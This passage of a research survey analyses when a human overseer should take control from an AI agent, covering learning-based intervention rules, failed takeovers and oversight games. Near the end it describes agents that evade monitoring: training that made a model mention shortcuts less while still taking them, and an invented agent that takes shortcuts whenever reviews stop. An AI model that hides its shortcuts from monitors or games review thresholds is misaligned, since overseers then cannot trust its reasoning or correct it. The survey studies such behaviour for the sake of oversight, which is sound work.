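This formulation makes learning easier. With exact timing, a small change to the rule may have no effect on a simulated run or may suddenly move a handoff. With rates, a small change to the rule slightly changes the probability of each handoff, so an algorithm can estimate from simulated runs which changes would improve the score. Denkert, Pham and Warin (2024), in *Control randomisation approach for policy gradient and application to reinforcement learning*, explain that the best achievable value is often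 the same in both formulations if the rate can grow without limit. But they warn that the best exact-time rule is not straightforward to find from the rate version. Yan and colleagues keep the limit of 4 and the penalty for high rates, so they solve a somewhat different problem.

It is also why their model can't represent an emergency stop, which has to act immediately and with certainty. If the eight units of time are an eight-hour day, a takeover at the maximum rate takes 15 minutes on average, but it takes longer than that in 37% of cases and over an hour in 2%. A higher limit would shorten the wait but not remove it. It would also increase the charge, because a handoff at a constant rate ν incurs an average charge of 0.15ν on top of the fee. For an average wait of one minute, the charge would be 9, or 45 times the fee.

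### How Hawkes-PPO learns

Yan and colleagues train the overseer with an algorithm they call Hawkes-PPO. It is a version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that improves a decision rule by trial and error in small steps. It works as follows:

1. The algorithm summarises the history in 40 running totals, 20 for each type of incident. Every incident adds 1 to each of its type's totals. The fastest total fades in about a fifth of a unit of time and the slowest in about four, so together they can approximate many patterns of fading.
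2. At each decision, the overseer receives these totals, the time, the project's quality, the current mode and the number of incidents so far. In agent mode it also receives the agent's proposed action. It never receives the true incident rates.
3. A neural network turns this information into three choices: how much to work, how much to check and how fast to switch. A second network predicts the future score. Each mode has its own pair of networks.
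4. The algorithm simulates 1,024 projects at once, half of them starting in each mode, and varies the choices at random to explore alternatives.
5. After 32 decisions in each project, it compares the results with the predictions. It makes choices that did better than predicted more likely and the others less likely. PPO stops rewarding further change once a choice has become about 20% more or less likely than before.
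6. It repeats this 480 times, covering 15.7 million decisions, and keeps the version with the best average score on separate test runs.

After training, the overseer no longer varies its choices at random, but handoffs still happen at random times. In one simulated run, control changed hands four times. Incidents while the agent was in control raised the rate of takeover. During two periods of human control without incidents, checking fell and the rate of hand-back rose as the memory of earlier incidents faded.

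### Results in simulation

The researchers compared policies on 4,096 new simulated runs from each starting mode. Scores are negative because costs exceed the project's value, and higher scores are better.

| Policy | Agent in control first | Human in control first |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal policy with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Hawkes-PPO | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| PPO without the running totals | −95.0 | −97.2 |
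| Agent alone | −98.1 | |
| Human alone | | −96.0 |

Hawkes-PPO beat the agent alone by 4.5 points and the human alone by 1.4. At least 64 points of each loss are a volatility penalty that remains even with perfect checking, so these gains are larger than they look. Starting with the agent, Hawkes-PPO closed 93% of the gap between the agent alone and the policy with full information. Starting with the human, it closed 75% of the gap between the human alone and the full-information policy.

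The memory of incidents accounts for only part of the improvement. When the agent started in control, PPO gained 3.2 of the 4.5 points without the running totals, though it still received the incident counts. When the human started, PPO without the totals did worse than never switching, so the improvement there depended on them. But the totals did not help two other learning algorithms. When the agent started, adding them lowered the score from −94.8 to −95.8 with soft actor-critic and from −95.6 to −95.8 with deep deterministic policy gradient. Both also did slightly worse with the totals when the human started. Past incidents raise the risk of new ones in this simulation, so the information was useful, but these algorithms did not learn to use it within the training allowed.

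Yan and colleagues then changed one condition at a time and trained a new policy for each case:

| Condition | Human time, agent first | Human time, human first | Incidents per run, agent first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the excitation | 0.9% | 5.3% | 5.6 |
| Baseline | 46.4% | 58.4% | 5.4 |
| 1.5 times the excitation | 73.6% | 98.1% | 5.1 |
| Fixed human cost 25% lower | 76.0% | 99.6% | 5.1 |
| Fixed human cost 25% higher | 13.7% | 19.1% | 6.2 |

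Excitation here means how strongly past incidents raise the rate of new ones. When it is weak, the overseer leaves the agent in control almost all the time. As it gets strong, the human works most of the time and the number of incidents falls slightly. The number can't fall much further because checking can't prevent background incidents, which average 4.8 per run.

When the fixed cost of human control rises, the human checks harder while in control but spends much less time in control. When the agent starts in control, raising this cost from 25% below baseline to 25% above it cuts total checking effort by about three quarters. The share of runs with at least three incidents within one unit of time rises from 37% to 57%.

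The published intervals omit variation between training runs, and the results for different handoff fees suggest that this variation could be large. When the researchers doubled the fee and trained a new policy, it scored −96.2 with the human starting in control. The original policy made two handoffs per run, so it would have scored about −95.1 at the doubled fee. The new policy therefore did about 1.1 points worse than the original, even though it was trained for the doubled fee. This difference is most of the 1.4-point gain over the human alone, so that gain is much less certain than the 4.5-point gain over the agent alone.

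### What the overseer would need in practice

A real overseer may not learn of incidents as promptly as the model assumes. In the log study, reviewers labelled incidents afterwards, sometimes using evidence that appeared only later in the session. Such a delay could remove most of the benefit of tracking recent errors. In the model fitted to the GitHub sessions, even the slowest memory fades by 96% within ten minutes, so a monitor that took ten minutes to confirm an error would report it too late to help predict the next one. Yan and colleagues prove a bound on the loss when the overseer can't observe the agent's internal error, but their theorem still assumes that incidents are visible.

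Yan and colleagues also assume that supervision helps. The factor 1 − *e* in their simulation makes checking weaken the effect of past incidents, but the logs don't measure whether a human who takes over has that effect. The closest support they cite is an experiment in which outside feedback, including feedback written by people, helped language models repair code, though how much it helped depended on the quality of the feedback. They chose the simulation's incident rates and costs for illustration instead of estimating them from the logs, so the percentages of human time are not recommendations for real projects.

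Researchers could test the assumption by replaying runs, as Zhang and colleagues did with household tasks. Each run would restart just after an error. In some copies the agent would continue alone, and in others a human would correct the error and hand control back. If later errors were equally common in both groups, the clusters of errors would probably come from hard tasks, and correcting the first error would do little to prevent the rest.

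## Can an overseer learn when to intervene?

The thresholds worked out so far depend on facts that an overseer may not have, such as how fast the risk changes and how often the agent recovers by itself. Hawkes-PPO learned its rule by trial and error, but in a simulation where the researchers had set those values. The overseer of a real agent has to learn them from experience, and it can find out what the agent would do next only by leaving the agent in control.

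Researchers have proved that some learning methods eventually find the best rule for when to intervene, and in a few cases they have also bounded the losses during learning. They developed most of these methods before today's language-model agents existed, and tested them on simulated cars, robots and simple games.

### Whether to act, and how

*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error from rewards. In its standard form, the learner chooses an action at every step, and doing nothing is one of many options. LICRA, a 2022 method by Mguni and colleagues, splits this choice between two policies. One proposes an action, such as rolling back three commits, and the other decides whether to carry it out or do nothing. Every action has some minimum cost.

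As before, a Bellman step compares the best immediate intervention with waiting. It turns a guess *v*(*s*) of each state's value into a better one:

$$Tv(s)=\max\Big\{\mathcal{M}v(s),\;\;R(s,0)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big]\Big\}.$$

Here *R*(*s*, 0) is the reward for doing nothing, *s*′ is the state that follows, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. Mguni and colleagues prove that *T* is a *contraction*, meaning that applying it to any two guesses of *v* shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. This holds because both options discount the future by γ, and taking the larger of two numbers can't widen a gap. Applying *T* repeatedly therefore leads from any first guess to the true values. With γ = 0.99, 459 repetitions remove at least 99% of the error.

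Applying *T* requires knowing the probabilities of the next states, whereas *Q-learning* uses experience. After each step, the learner moves its estimate for that state and action a fraction α of the way towards the result it just saw. Mguni and colleagues state that their version converges to the true values with probability 1 if, for each state and action, the fractions add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. The fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions. The first condition is hard to meet because the learner must keep returning to every state and trying every option there, including waiting when waiting looks dangerous.

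The published rule also has a flaw when outcomes are random. It compares the value of intervening with a single observed outcome of waiting, and updates its estimate toward whichever is larger. Suppose that intervening is worth 0, while waiting gains 10 or loses 12 with equal probability. Waiting is worth −1 on average, so the true value of the state is 0. But the rule updates toward 10 half the time and toward 0 the other half, so its estimate settles around 5. Ordinary Q-learning, with waiting as one of the actions, avoids this because it averages the outcomes of each option before comparing them. The flaw also disappears when outcomes are certain, as they were in the one experiment that used the rule. In that experiment, a steady wind carried the learner part of the way across a small grid without it having to act, and the best plan was to wait two steps and then make one jump to the goal.

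Most problems have too many states for a table of estimates. If the learner approximates the value function by a weighted sum of fixed features, another theorem shows that its final error is at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times the smallest error any such sum could achieve. This factor is about seven when γ = 0.99. No theorem covers the neural networks that Mguni and colleagues used in their main experiments.

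Those networks did well by the standards of the time. In a highway simulation with a penalty for each use of the accelerator or brake, LICRA's average final score was 2.63, compared with 0.24 for PPO alone. In another driving task, where the car had to stop within a marked stretch of road, LICRA's lead over PPO was largest when that stretch was a tenth of the road and shrank as the stretch got longer. This suits an overseer, who should leave a good agent alone most of the time.

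LICRA can also work within a quota of interventions. Its state then includes how many interventions remain, as any strict quota requires, and the learner receives a large penalty if that number goes below zero. If the penalty is large enough, the best rule never exceeds the quota, but a learner that hasn't yet found this rule may exceed it.

### A separate safety agent

Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *DESTA*, applied the same idea to overrides. A Task Agent tries to earn as much reward as possible. A Safety Agent sees each action the Task Agent proposes and can replace it with one of its own, at a fixed cost *c*. The Safety Agent maximises

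$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,(-L_t-c\,I_t)\Big],$$

where $L_t$ is the harm from safety violations at step *t*, and $I_t$ is 1 if it overrides and 0 if not. It should override when this prevents more than *c* of expected future losses. The reward for the task does not appear in the formula, so *c* is all that stops the Safety Agent from interrupting useful work.

The convergence theorems assume the Task Agent's behaviour is fixed. For any fixed behaviour, repeating the Bellman step leads to the Safety Agent's best value function. The Q-learning theorem has the same form as LICRA's, with a single observed outcome inside the maximum. Learning the values and the intervention rule together was unstable in practice, so the researchers trained the intervention rule with standard policy-gradient methods, which the theorems don't cover.

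One test was a network of one-way routes. Reaching the goal added 100 to the score and each step subtracted 5, but each place in an unsafe zone had a 50% chance of a penalty of 100. The shortest path went through that zone, and the best safe route scored 70. DESTA learned the safe route faster than six standard methods, which tended to cross the unsafe zone. In a second test, an agent that had learned only to maximise reward behaved safely once a Safety Agent was added. This second test is closer to the situation of someone overseeing a finished agent.

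### Learning which driver to trust

The theorems for LICRA and DESTA give no upper limit on how much the overseer loses while it learns. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues proved such a limit for switching between human and machine drivers, in work first posted in 2020. They measured the loss by *regret*, which is how much more the overseer loses in total than it would have if it had known all the probabilities and used the best switching rule.

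Their algorithm, UCRL2-MC, treats each step of a drive as two layers: the driver in control picks an action, and then the road responds. It works as follows:

1. From earlier drives, it estimates how often each driver picks each action in each state, and how often each action leads to each next state.
2. It puts a margin of error around every estimate. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations.
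3. It assumes the most favourable probabilities within those margins, and works backwards from the last step to find the best switching rule for them.
4. It uses that rule for one drive and adds the new observations to its records.

The third step is known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. A driver whom the algorithm has rarely tried has wide margins, so the algorithm rates it highly and gives it a turn. If it drives badly, the margins narrow around the bad results and it gets fewer turns. This is an efficient way to learn, but it is the opposite of cautious, because an overseer that followed it would be most willing to trust an agent in the situations where it had seen the agent least.

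With high probability, the regret over *T* steps is at most of the order of

$$L\,|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms, where *L* is the number of steps in a drive, |*S*| the number of states and |*A*| the number of actions. The average regret per step therefore falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, and halving it takes four times as many steps. For a single team, an older general-purpose algorithm called UCRL2 has a similar bound, with the number of drivers in place of the number of actions. The two layers help when several teams use similar roads, because what one team learns about the road is useful to the others. For ten teams with two drivers, three actions and 1,875 states, the bound for UCRL2-MC is about 43% of the bound for UCRL2, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

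Those sizes match the researchers' simulation. A car moved along a three-lane road for ten steps, with penalties of 2 for driving over grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for hitting another car. The machine had trained on roads without traffic. The simulated human judged the next cells with random errors, but did better than the machine in heavy traffic. UCRL2-MC learned to use the machine on quiet roads and the human when traffic increased. Over 20,000 drives, its regret was comparable to that of UCRL2, while regret kept growing at a steady rate when either driver was left in permanent control. With ten teams, UCRL2-MC clearly did better than UCRL2. No real people drove, and the analysis assumes that switching drivers does not change how anyone drives.

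### Learning from human feedback

UCRL2-MC needs a known cost for every outcome, but often the only available measure is someone's opinion of how things went. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan, ICLR 2025) introduces AGSA, a system that trains an overseer on such opinions. The overseer, called a gating agent, watches a second agent learn a task and decides when to ask a human to take over. The human takes control for a fixed number of steps, then says whether the request was justified and whether this turn went better than the last one.

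From the comparisons, the system estimates a reward for every step. It assumes that if two turns σ and σ′ have total rewards *r*(σ) and *r*(σ′), the human prefers σ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(\sigma)}}{e^{r(\sigma)}+e^{r(\sigma')}}.$$

A lead of 2 in total reward, for example, means an 88% chance of being preferred. The gating agent combines this reward with the human's verdicts on its requests to learn the long-run values of asking and not asking, and it asks when asking has the higher value. It therefore learns intervention values, not just a failure score. The supervised agent receives −1 for any action just before a takeover and 0 for its other actions, and it does not copy the human, who may drive badly.

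Xue and colleagues prove two performance bounds. If the estimated reward is never wrong by more than ε at any step, the human and the agent together do at least as well as the better of the two would alone, minus at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Under the second bound, the trained agent's performance when acting alone is within twice that amount of the human's. These guarantees are weak unless the estimates are very accurate. With γ = 0.99, the first bound allows a loss of up to 20,000ε. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, no policy can earn more than 100 in total, so this bound is uninformative unless ε is below 0.005. The first bound also assumes that the gating agent learns only from the comparisons, but in the experiments it also learned from the verdicts on its requests.

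In one experiment, students with little or no experience of the simulator helped train a simulated car, using controls with random delays. Each method had 20,000 steps of training. With PVP and RLIF, a human watched throughout and decided when to step in. EnsembleDAgger prompted the human for help when the agent was uncertain.

| Method | Steps needing a human | Safety cost in training | Success alone on new roads |
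|---|---|---|---|
| AGSA | 40% | 51 | 40% |
| RLIF | 100% | 63 | 19% |
| PVP | 100% | 64 | 17% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 87% | 55 | 0% |

AGSA needed the least human time, had the lowest safety cost in training and produced the best driver. That driver had a higher safety cost per test drive than RLIF's, 5.8 against 3.9, perhaps because it drove further. In a separate experiment with simulated robots, where trained programs replaced the humans, longer takeovers made the results worse. On one robot, extending each takeover from four steps to ten cut the average score from 94 to 31.

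The success rates come from the agent driving alone after training, so they measure how well the interventions taught it, not how well the gating agent would protect people from a finished agent. People also judge only the moments when the gating agent asks for help, so nobody corrects it directly for failing to ask. In their 2026 experiments with language-model agents, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by replaying runs and training on the outcome of every option.

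### What exploring means for an overseer

An overseer that can't replay a run sees only the outcome of the choice it made. Suppose it believes that 80% of the runs flagged by a monitor would fail if left alone. A failure costs $100 and a takeover costs $40, so the overseer takes over every flagged run. If only 30% of these runs would fail, leaving them alone would cost $30 on average. But the overseer will never learn this, because it never leaves a flagged run alone.

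To find out, the overseer has to *explore* by sometimes letting an agent continue when it looks likely to fail. Suppose it picks 50 of the next 1,000 flagged runs at random and leaves them alone. If the true failure rate is 30%, about 15 of them will fail. That is far too few to fit the 80% estimate, so the overseer can stop taking over and save an average of $10 on every later flagged run. If the 80% estimate was right, about 40 of the 50 will fail, and the experiment costs $2,000 more than taking over would have.

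The overseer can also explore by taking over runs that look healthy, to learn how well takeovers work there. This mostly wastes time, although it can spoil some good runs. Exploring by leaving a risky agent in control can do real damage. Regret simply adds up these losses, so a rule with low average regret may still allow a disaster early on. If one of the 50 runs could delete a production database, the overseer should not leave a risky agent in control just to learn what happens.

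### How fast an overseer can learn

Christensen and Strauch (2020), in *Nonparametric learning for impulse control problems*, worked out how much exploration an impulse controller needs when it doesn't know how the state tends to move. In their example, a forest owner fells the timber when its volume reaches a level *y*, earns *g*(*y*) after paying a fixed cost, and starts again from zero. The timber takes an average time ξ(*y*) to grow to *y*, so the owner earns *g*(*y*)/ξ(*y*) per unit of time. The best threshold maximises this ratio, but the owner doesn't know ξ.

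An owner who estimates ξ from early data, fells at the level that looks best, and keeps updating the estimate can get stuck at the wrong level permanently, because an owner who always fells at one level never sees how fast the trees grow beyond it. The same can happen in the rollback problem. An overseer that settled on rolling back at a harm rate of 2, when the best threshold is 3, would never collect evidence about what happens between the two.

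Christensen and Strauch's solution alternates between exploring and using the best threshold found so far. To explore, the owner leaves the forest alone until it has reached a high level ζ and then returned to zero by itself. After a total exploration time *S*, using the estimated threshold loses at most an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{S}$ per unit of time. Exploring earns nothing, so it loses a total amount proportional to *S*.

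If *S* grows as $T^a$ over a total time *T*, the loss from exploring is of order $T^a$ and the loss from imperfect thresholds is of order $T^{1-a/2}$. The two grow equally fast when *a* = 2/3. The total regret is then of order $T^{2/3}$, and the average regret is of order

$$T^{-1/3}.$$

Halving the average regret therefore requires running eight times as long. If the exploration time were exactly $T^{2/3}$, it would take up 10% of the first 1,000 hours and 1% of the first million.

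The result assumes the state is a single number the controller can watch continuously. The controller must also know the rewards, the size of the random fluctuations and a level ζ that no sensible threshold would exceed. Waiting for the state to return to zero by itself would be reckless with many AI agents. Christensen and Strauch chose this waiting rule for mathematical convenience and mention resetting the state at ζ as a natural alternative.

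They also suggest leaving a small, representative part of the forest unharvested and using what is learned there to manage the rest. An overseer could similarly run copies of the agent in a sandbox, where their mistakes do no harm. Observations would then arrive all the time, so *S* would equal *T*, and by the same calculation the average regret would fall as $T^{-1/2}$. For this to work, the copies would have to behave as the agent does in real work.

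A cleverer way of estimating the threshold would not help much in general. Christensen, Dexheimer and Strauch (2023), in *Data-driven optimal stopping*, considered a learner who watches the process for a time *T* without intervening and then has to choose a threshold. They proved that no method can guarantee an expected loss that shrinks faster than $T^{-1/2}$ across all the problems they allow. The earlier estimator already achieves this rate, so only the constant could improve. (This limit applies to choosing a threshold after observation, and does not prove that $T^{-1/3}$ is the best possible average regret when exploring and acting alternate.)

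Learning is faster if the best threshold stands out clearly from the others. Christensen and colleagues describe this with a number β. Every threshold that loses at most Δ must lie within a distance proportional to $\Delta^\beta$ of a best one. For β below 1, the expected loss falls as

$$T^{-1/(2-2\beta)}.$$

If the earnings form a smooth peak, the loss grows with the square of the error in the threshold, so β is 1/2 and the expected loss falls as $T^{-1}$. If the peak is a sharp corner, β is 1 and the loss falls exponentially. The rollback problem has a smooth peak, which is why moderate errors in the interval reduce earnings only slightly. Repeating the earlier calculation with the faster $T^{-1}$ rate suggests that a problem with a smooth peak needs exploration time of order $\sqrt{T}$, for an average regret of order $T^{-1/2}$.

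### Why random timing helps

Hawkes-PPO used random switching times so that a small change to its rule would change the results gradually. An algorithm can then estimate the *gradient*, which is how much the expected cost changes with each small change to the rule.

Suppose the overseer intervenes once in a run, at a rate ν(*x*) that depends on the state *x* and on some adjustable parameters θ. If the intervention comes at time τ and the run costs *C* in total, the gradient of the expected cost is

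$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[C]=\mathbb{E}\bigg[C\,\bigg(\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\nu(X_\tau)}{\nu(X_\tau)}-\int_0^\tau\nabla_\theta\,\nu(X_s)\,ds\bigg)\bigg].$$

The large bracket measures how much a change in θ would raise or lower the probability of intervening at exactly that time. The formula does not contain the probabilities that govern the agent, because θ affects only when the overseer acts. An algorithm can therefore estimate the gradient from runs, without a model of the agent.

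For example, if the rate is a constant 2 per hour, the bracket is 1/2 − τ. Suppose the overseer intervenes after 0.1 hours in one run, at a cost of 10, and after 0.9 hours in another, at a cost of 20. The runs contribute 0.4 × 10 = 4 and −0.4 × 20 = −8, for an average of −2. The negative sign means that a higher rate would lower the cost, so the algorithm makes the overseer intervene a little sooner. Two runs are far too few in practice, and real algorithms average over thousands. Denkert, Pham and Warin's policy-gradient method also works with random interventions.

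The 2025 framework of Cao and colleagues randomises both the time and the size of an impulse. The overseer chooses a probability distribution over corrections, with a penalty, scaled by a parameter λ, for moving away from a reference distribution centred on a complete reset. The best choice weights the reference probability of each correction by $e^{-\text{cost}/\lambda}$, where the cost includes the expected future cost after the correction. If two rollbacks have equal reference probabilities and costs of 10 and 12, the overseer picks the lower-cost one 88% of the time when λ is 1, and almost always when λ is 0.1.

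A similar term, with its own parameter, encourages random timing. Cao and colleagues point out that a learner otherwise gets very little feedback about when to stop, because it receives the reward for stopping only when it stops. When the timing is random, the probability that the overseer has not yet intervened falls gradually, so every moment of a run contributes to the estimate.

They prove that the randomised problem has a unique solution and that, under extra boundedness conditions, its value approaches that of the original problem as both parameters shrink to zero. Their scheme for improving the rule converges geometrically, meaning each round removes at least a fixed share of the remaining error. On a standard one-dimensional problem, a version that learned from data without a model came close to the classical solution.

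Randomness also makes the overseer explore, since it will sometimes wait where intervening looks better. Larger values of the two parameters produce more varied experience, and so more information about the alternatives, but also more bad decisions. Developers can therefore train with large values in a simulator or sandbox and reduce them before the overseer supervises an agent whose mistakes matter.

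## What if the agent or the human responds to the rule?

The theory so far assumes that a takeover always works and that the agent behaves the same way whatever rule the overseer uses. But a human may be too slow or too busy to take control when the rule requires it, and an agent may change its behaviour because of the rule. Allowing for failed takeovers requires only a modest correction to the theory, but an agent that responds to the rule turns the control problem into a game, for which the theorems give weaker guarantees.

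### When a takeover can fail

In *Flip-Team*, a human who tries to take over from an agent succeeds with probability *p*. An attempt can fail because of, for example, a delay in the interface. The human incurs a switching cost *h* whether or not the attempt succeeds. The agent can also request a handoff at a cost *a*, which guarantees the takeover. The human and the agent share all costs and try to minimize the total.

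As before, let *w* be the advantage of human control, meaning how much more the future costs with the agent in control than with the human. Compared with having the human in control already, the three options cost

$$\text{wait: } w,\qquad \text{override: } h+(1-p)\,w,\qquad \text{joint handoff: } h+a.$$

An override is better than waiting when

$$w\ge\frac{h}{p}.$$

A human who keeps trying needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so *h*/*p* is the expected total cost of getting control. A joint handoff is better than an override when *w* is above *a*/(1 − *p*), because it removes the chance of failure. Overriding is therefore the best option only between these two levels, and the lower one is below the upper one only if

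$$p\ge\frac{h}{h+a}.$$

With *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2, this minimum is 0.6. If *p* is 0.7, the human should override when the advantage is between 0.43 and 0.67, and the two should hand off together when it is above 0.67. If *p* is 0.5, they should wait until the advantage reaches 0.5 and then hand off together.

When *p* is below the minimum, the published theorem instead has the two hand off as soon as *w* passes *a*/(1 − *p*), which is less than the handoff cost. With *p* = 0.3, they would incur a cost of 0.5 for an advantage of 0.29. The proof compares a joint handoff with an override but not with waiting. Adding that comparison gives the correct level, *h* + *a*.

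The minimum for *p* also depends on whether the agent cooperates. If the agent never requests a handoff, the third option disappears, and the human should override whenever *w* is at least *h*/*p*, however small *p* is.

Unreliable takeovers need not change the risk thresholds much. In the two-threshold illustration, each handoff cost $9, and the human took over at a harm rate of 16 and handed back at 4. If each takeover attempt works half the time and the human can retry at once, a takeover costs $18 on average and a round trip costs $27, which moves the thresholds only to about 16.9 and 3.1. But retries are often not independent. Someone who misses the first alert because they are in a meeting will probably miss the second, and the agent keeps doing harm in the meantime.

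### The simulations

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, by the same researchers, applies the rule to a simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, that must descend to a target height in three seconds. The "human" is a control program that corrects errors quickly at a high cost, and the agent is a program that corrects them more slowly at a lower cost. The switching costs are 0.3 and 0.2, so the minimum *p* is again 0.6. The researchers set *p* to 0.3 at the start of the flight, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 near the end, and averaged the results over 1,000 flights.

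| Rule | Total cost | Switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Human throughout | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Agent throughout | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human when the error is above 1 | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

The Flip-Team rule had a 6% lower cost than permanent human control and an 11% lower cost than permanent agent control. (The paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%, which its results contradict.) The rule based only on the current error did worse than never switching. The researchers attribute this to unnecessary switches, but this rule switched about half as often as Flip-Team, so the timing of its switches was probably the problem. Their description of the best policy is also hard to reconcile with the theorem, because it has the human overriding from early in the flight, when *p* is 0.3 and an override should never be the best choice.

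Two further simulations in *Flip-Team* show how narrow the conditions for overriding can be. In the first, the minimum *p* was 0.636, but overriding became worthwhile only at about 0.68, because the advantage of human control also has to fall between the two levels. At *p* = 0.9, overriding was the best choice at 32 of 40 steps. In the second, which simulated keeping a car in its lane, the rule's worst-case cost was 18.65% below the agent's but only about 1% below the human's. Because *p* was 0.6, below the minimum of 0.667, every switch was a joint handoff under the theorem, so the result provides no evidence about overriding an agent that has not asked for help.

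Neither paper measured *p* on real operators, and the two define it differently. In *Flip-Team* it is the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds. In the quadrotor paper it is the human's inclination to step in, which the researchers expect to depend on trust, workload and the importance of the task. The *h*/*p* rule fits the first meaning better. Under the second, a human who doesn't try to take over spends no effort on switching, and if *h* counts only when a takeover happens, the threshold is *h* whatever *p* is.

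The quadrotor paper proposes estimating *p* from experience, as the share of occasions on which the human overrode an agent that had not requested a handoff. But a low share could mean either that the human was inattentive or that they correctly saw no need to override. If an agent needs overriding at 5% of steps and the human catches every one, the estimate is 5%, even though the human is perfectly reliable. A better estimate would count only the occasions when an override was needed, which could be created by staging faults. Anthropic's permission test did something similar, although its testers were approving commands, not taking control.

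### When each side knows something the other does not

A human who can always step in may still not know when to, because the agent has seen things she hasn't. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, models this as a game with a shared reward. The agent knows whether its proposed action is safe, and the human knows how much she would mind the possible outcomes. The agent can act at once or ask first. If it asks, the human can either trust it and let the action go ahead or oversee it, which lets her stop the action. She can't stop an action the agent takes without asking.

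In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a top shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, so the stack will probably fall. The operator can't see this. She believes there is a 70% chance that the grab is safe and worth 430, and a 30% chance that it is hazardous and worth −840. On average the grab is worth 49 to her, so she would allow it even if the robot asked, unless she took the question itself as a warning. Asking lowers the payoff by 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot grabs the item without asking, and the stack falls.

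If the human treats a request as no evidence of danger, she oversees only when her belief *q* that the action is hazardous is above

$$q^*=\frac{G+c_o}{G+L},$$

where *G* is the gain from a safe action, *L* the loss from a hazardous one and $c_o$ the cost of overseeing. In the example $c_o$ is zero, so *q*\* is 430/1,270, or about 0.34, just above her belief of 0.30. This is a one-shot belief threshold like the 25% worked out earlier for a single takeover decision.

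The outcome changes if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. A request then raises the operator's belief to 100%, and she stops the grab. Her earlier belief no longer matters. The robot still doesn't know whether this operator minds a falling stack, and if *b* is the probability that she does, asking is worthwhile when

$$b>\frac{c_a}{L-c_o},$$

where $c_a$ is the cost of asking. That is 100/840, or about 0.12. With *b* = 0.5, the shared understanding is worth an average of 96 per proposal. Harm that the two could have avoided therefore occurs when *b* is above its threshold but *q* is not above *q*\*.

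Requests work as warnings only if they are selective. A robot that asked before every grab would leave the operator's belief at 30%, and she would approve every time. Permission prompts have the same weakness when a fixed rule triggers them for a whole class of commands. This may be one reason Claude Code users approve nearly all prompts; another is that most of the commands are harmless. Tong suggests designing interfaces so that requests are credible, or rare enough to be informative.

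Over repeated rounds, the operator can also learn from results. A hazardous grab has a 90% chance of an accident that a sound rack would never cause, so she can infer from one accident that the rack is unsound. Alternatively, the robot can ask even though she will ignore the first request. In Tong's version, she takes the request into account one round late. Asking every time there is a hazard is then better than never asking if *b* is above the earlier threshold divided by the discount factor (0.13 for a discount factor of 0.9). Both ways of learning let the first hazardous action through, so neither protects against an irreversible one. Tong leaves open which combination of the two is best.

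Tong points out that the same problem arises when a coding agent finds a hidden bug that its own proposed change would expose, and a non-technical manager must decide whether to allow the change. The solution depends on the agent wanting to prevent the harm. If an agent did not share the human's goal, its silence would not be evidence of safety.

### When training changes the agent

Training can make an agent's behaviour shift with the rule even if the agent has no wish to avoid takeovers. AGSA, for example, penalises the supervised agent for any action just before a takeover. This discourages mistakes, but only those that lead to a takeover, so training can reduce takeovers either by making the agent better or by making its mistakes harder to notice.

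Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 runs go wrong, and that a monitor catches 80 of them, each time triggering a takeover. After the agent is trained to avoid takeovers, 50 runs go wrong and the monitor catches only 20. Takeovers have fallen by three quarters and failures by half, but undetected failures have risen from 20 to 30. An overseer who still believed that the monitor caught 80% of failures would see 20 takeovers and infer 25 failures, when there were 50.

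*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports a case of this kind at Google. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any released model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, so the model did not take fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

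The observation means that the share of shortcuts an overseer can catch by reading the reasoning can change during training. At best, the overseer could have caught 88.8% of the shortcuts at the start of the run and 63.6% at the end. Suppose that one solution in ten uses a shortcut and the overseer raises no false alarms. A solution whose reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut then has a 1.2% chance of containing one at the start and a 3.9% chance at the end. An overseer who kept using the old detection rate would underestimate the risk by a factor of about three. However, the run involved no takeovers and no overseer's threshold, and it is not evidence that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

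### From a control problem to a game

Some agents may also take the rule into account when choosing actions. If an agent knows the threshold and prefers to stay in control, its best action depends on where the threshold is. The earlier theorems don't allow for this. The convergence theorems for DESTA, for instance, assume that the supervised agent's behaviour is fixed.

An invented example shows what goes wrong. On each task, an agent either works carefully or takes a shortcut. The overseer loses 2 by reviewing a task, but the review repairs any shortcut. If a shortcut goes unreviewed, the overseer loses 20. The agent gains 1 from an unreviewed shortcut and loses 4 if a review finds one.

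Suppose past records show that the agent takes shortcuts in 5% of tasks. An overseer who treated that rate as fixed would expect to lose 1 per task without reviews. That is less than a review costs, so the overseer would stop reviewing. The agent would then take a shortcut every time, and the overseer would lose 20 per task. If the overseer reviewed every task instead, the agent would be careful, but the reviews would then find no shortcuts and the overseer would be tempted to stop.

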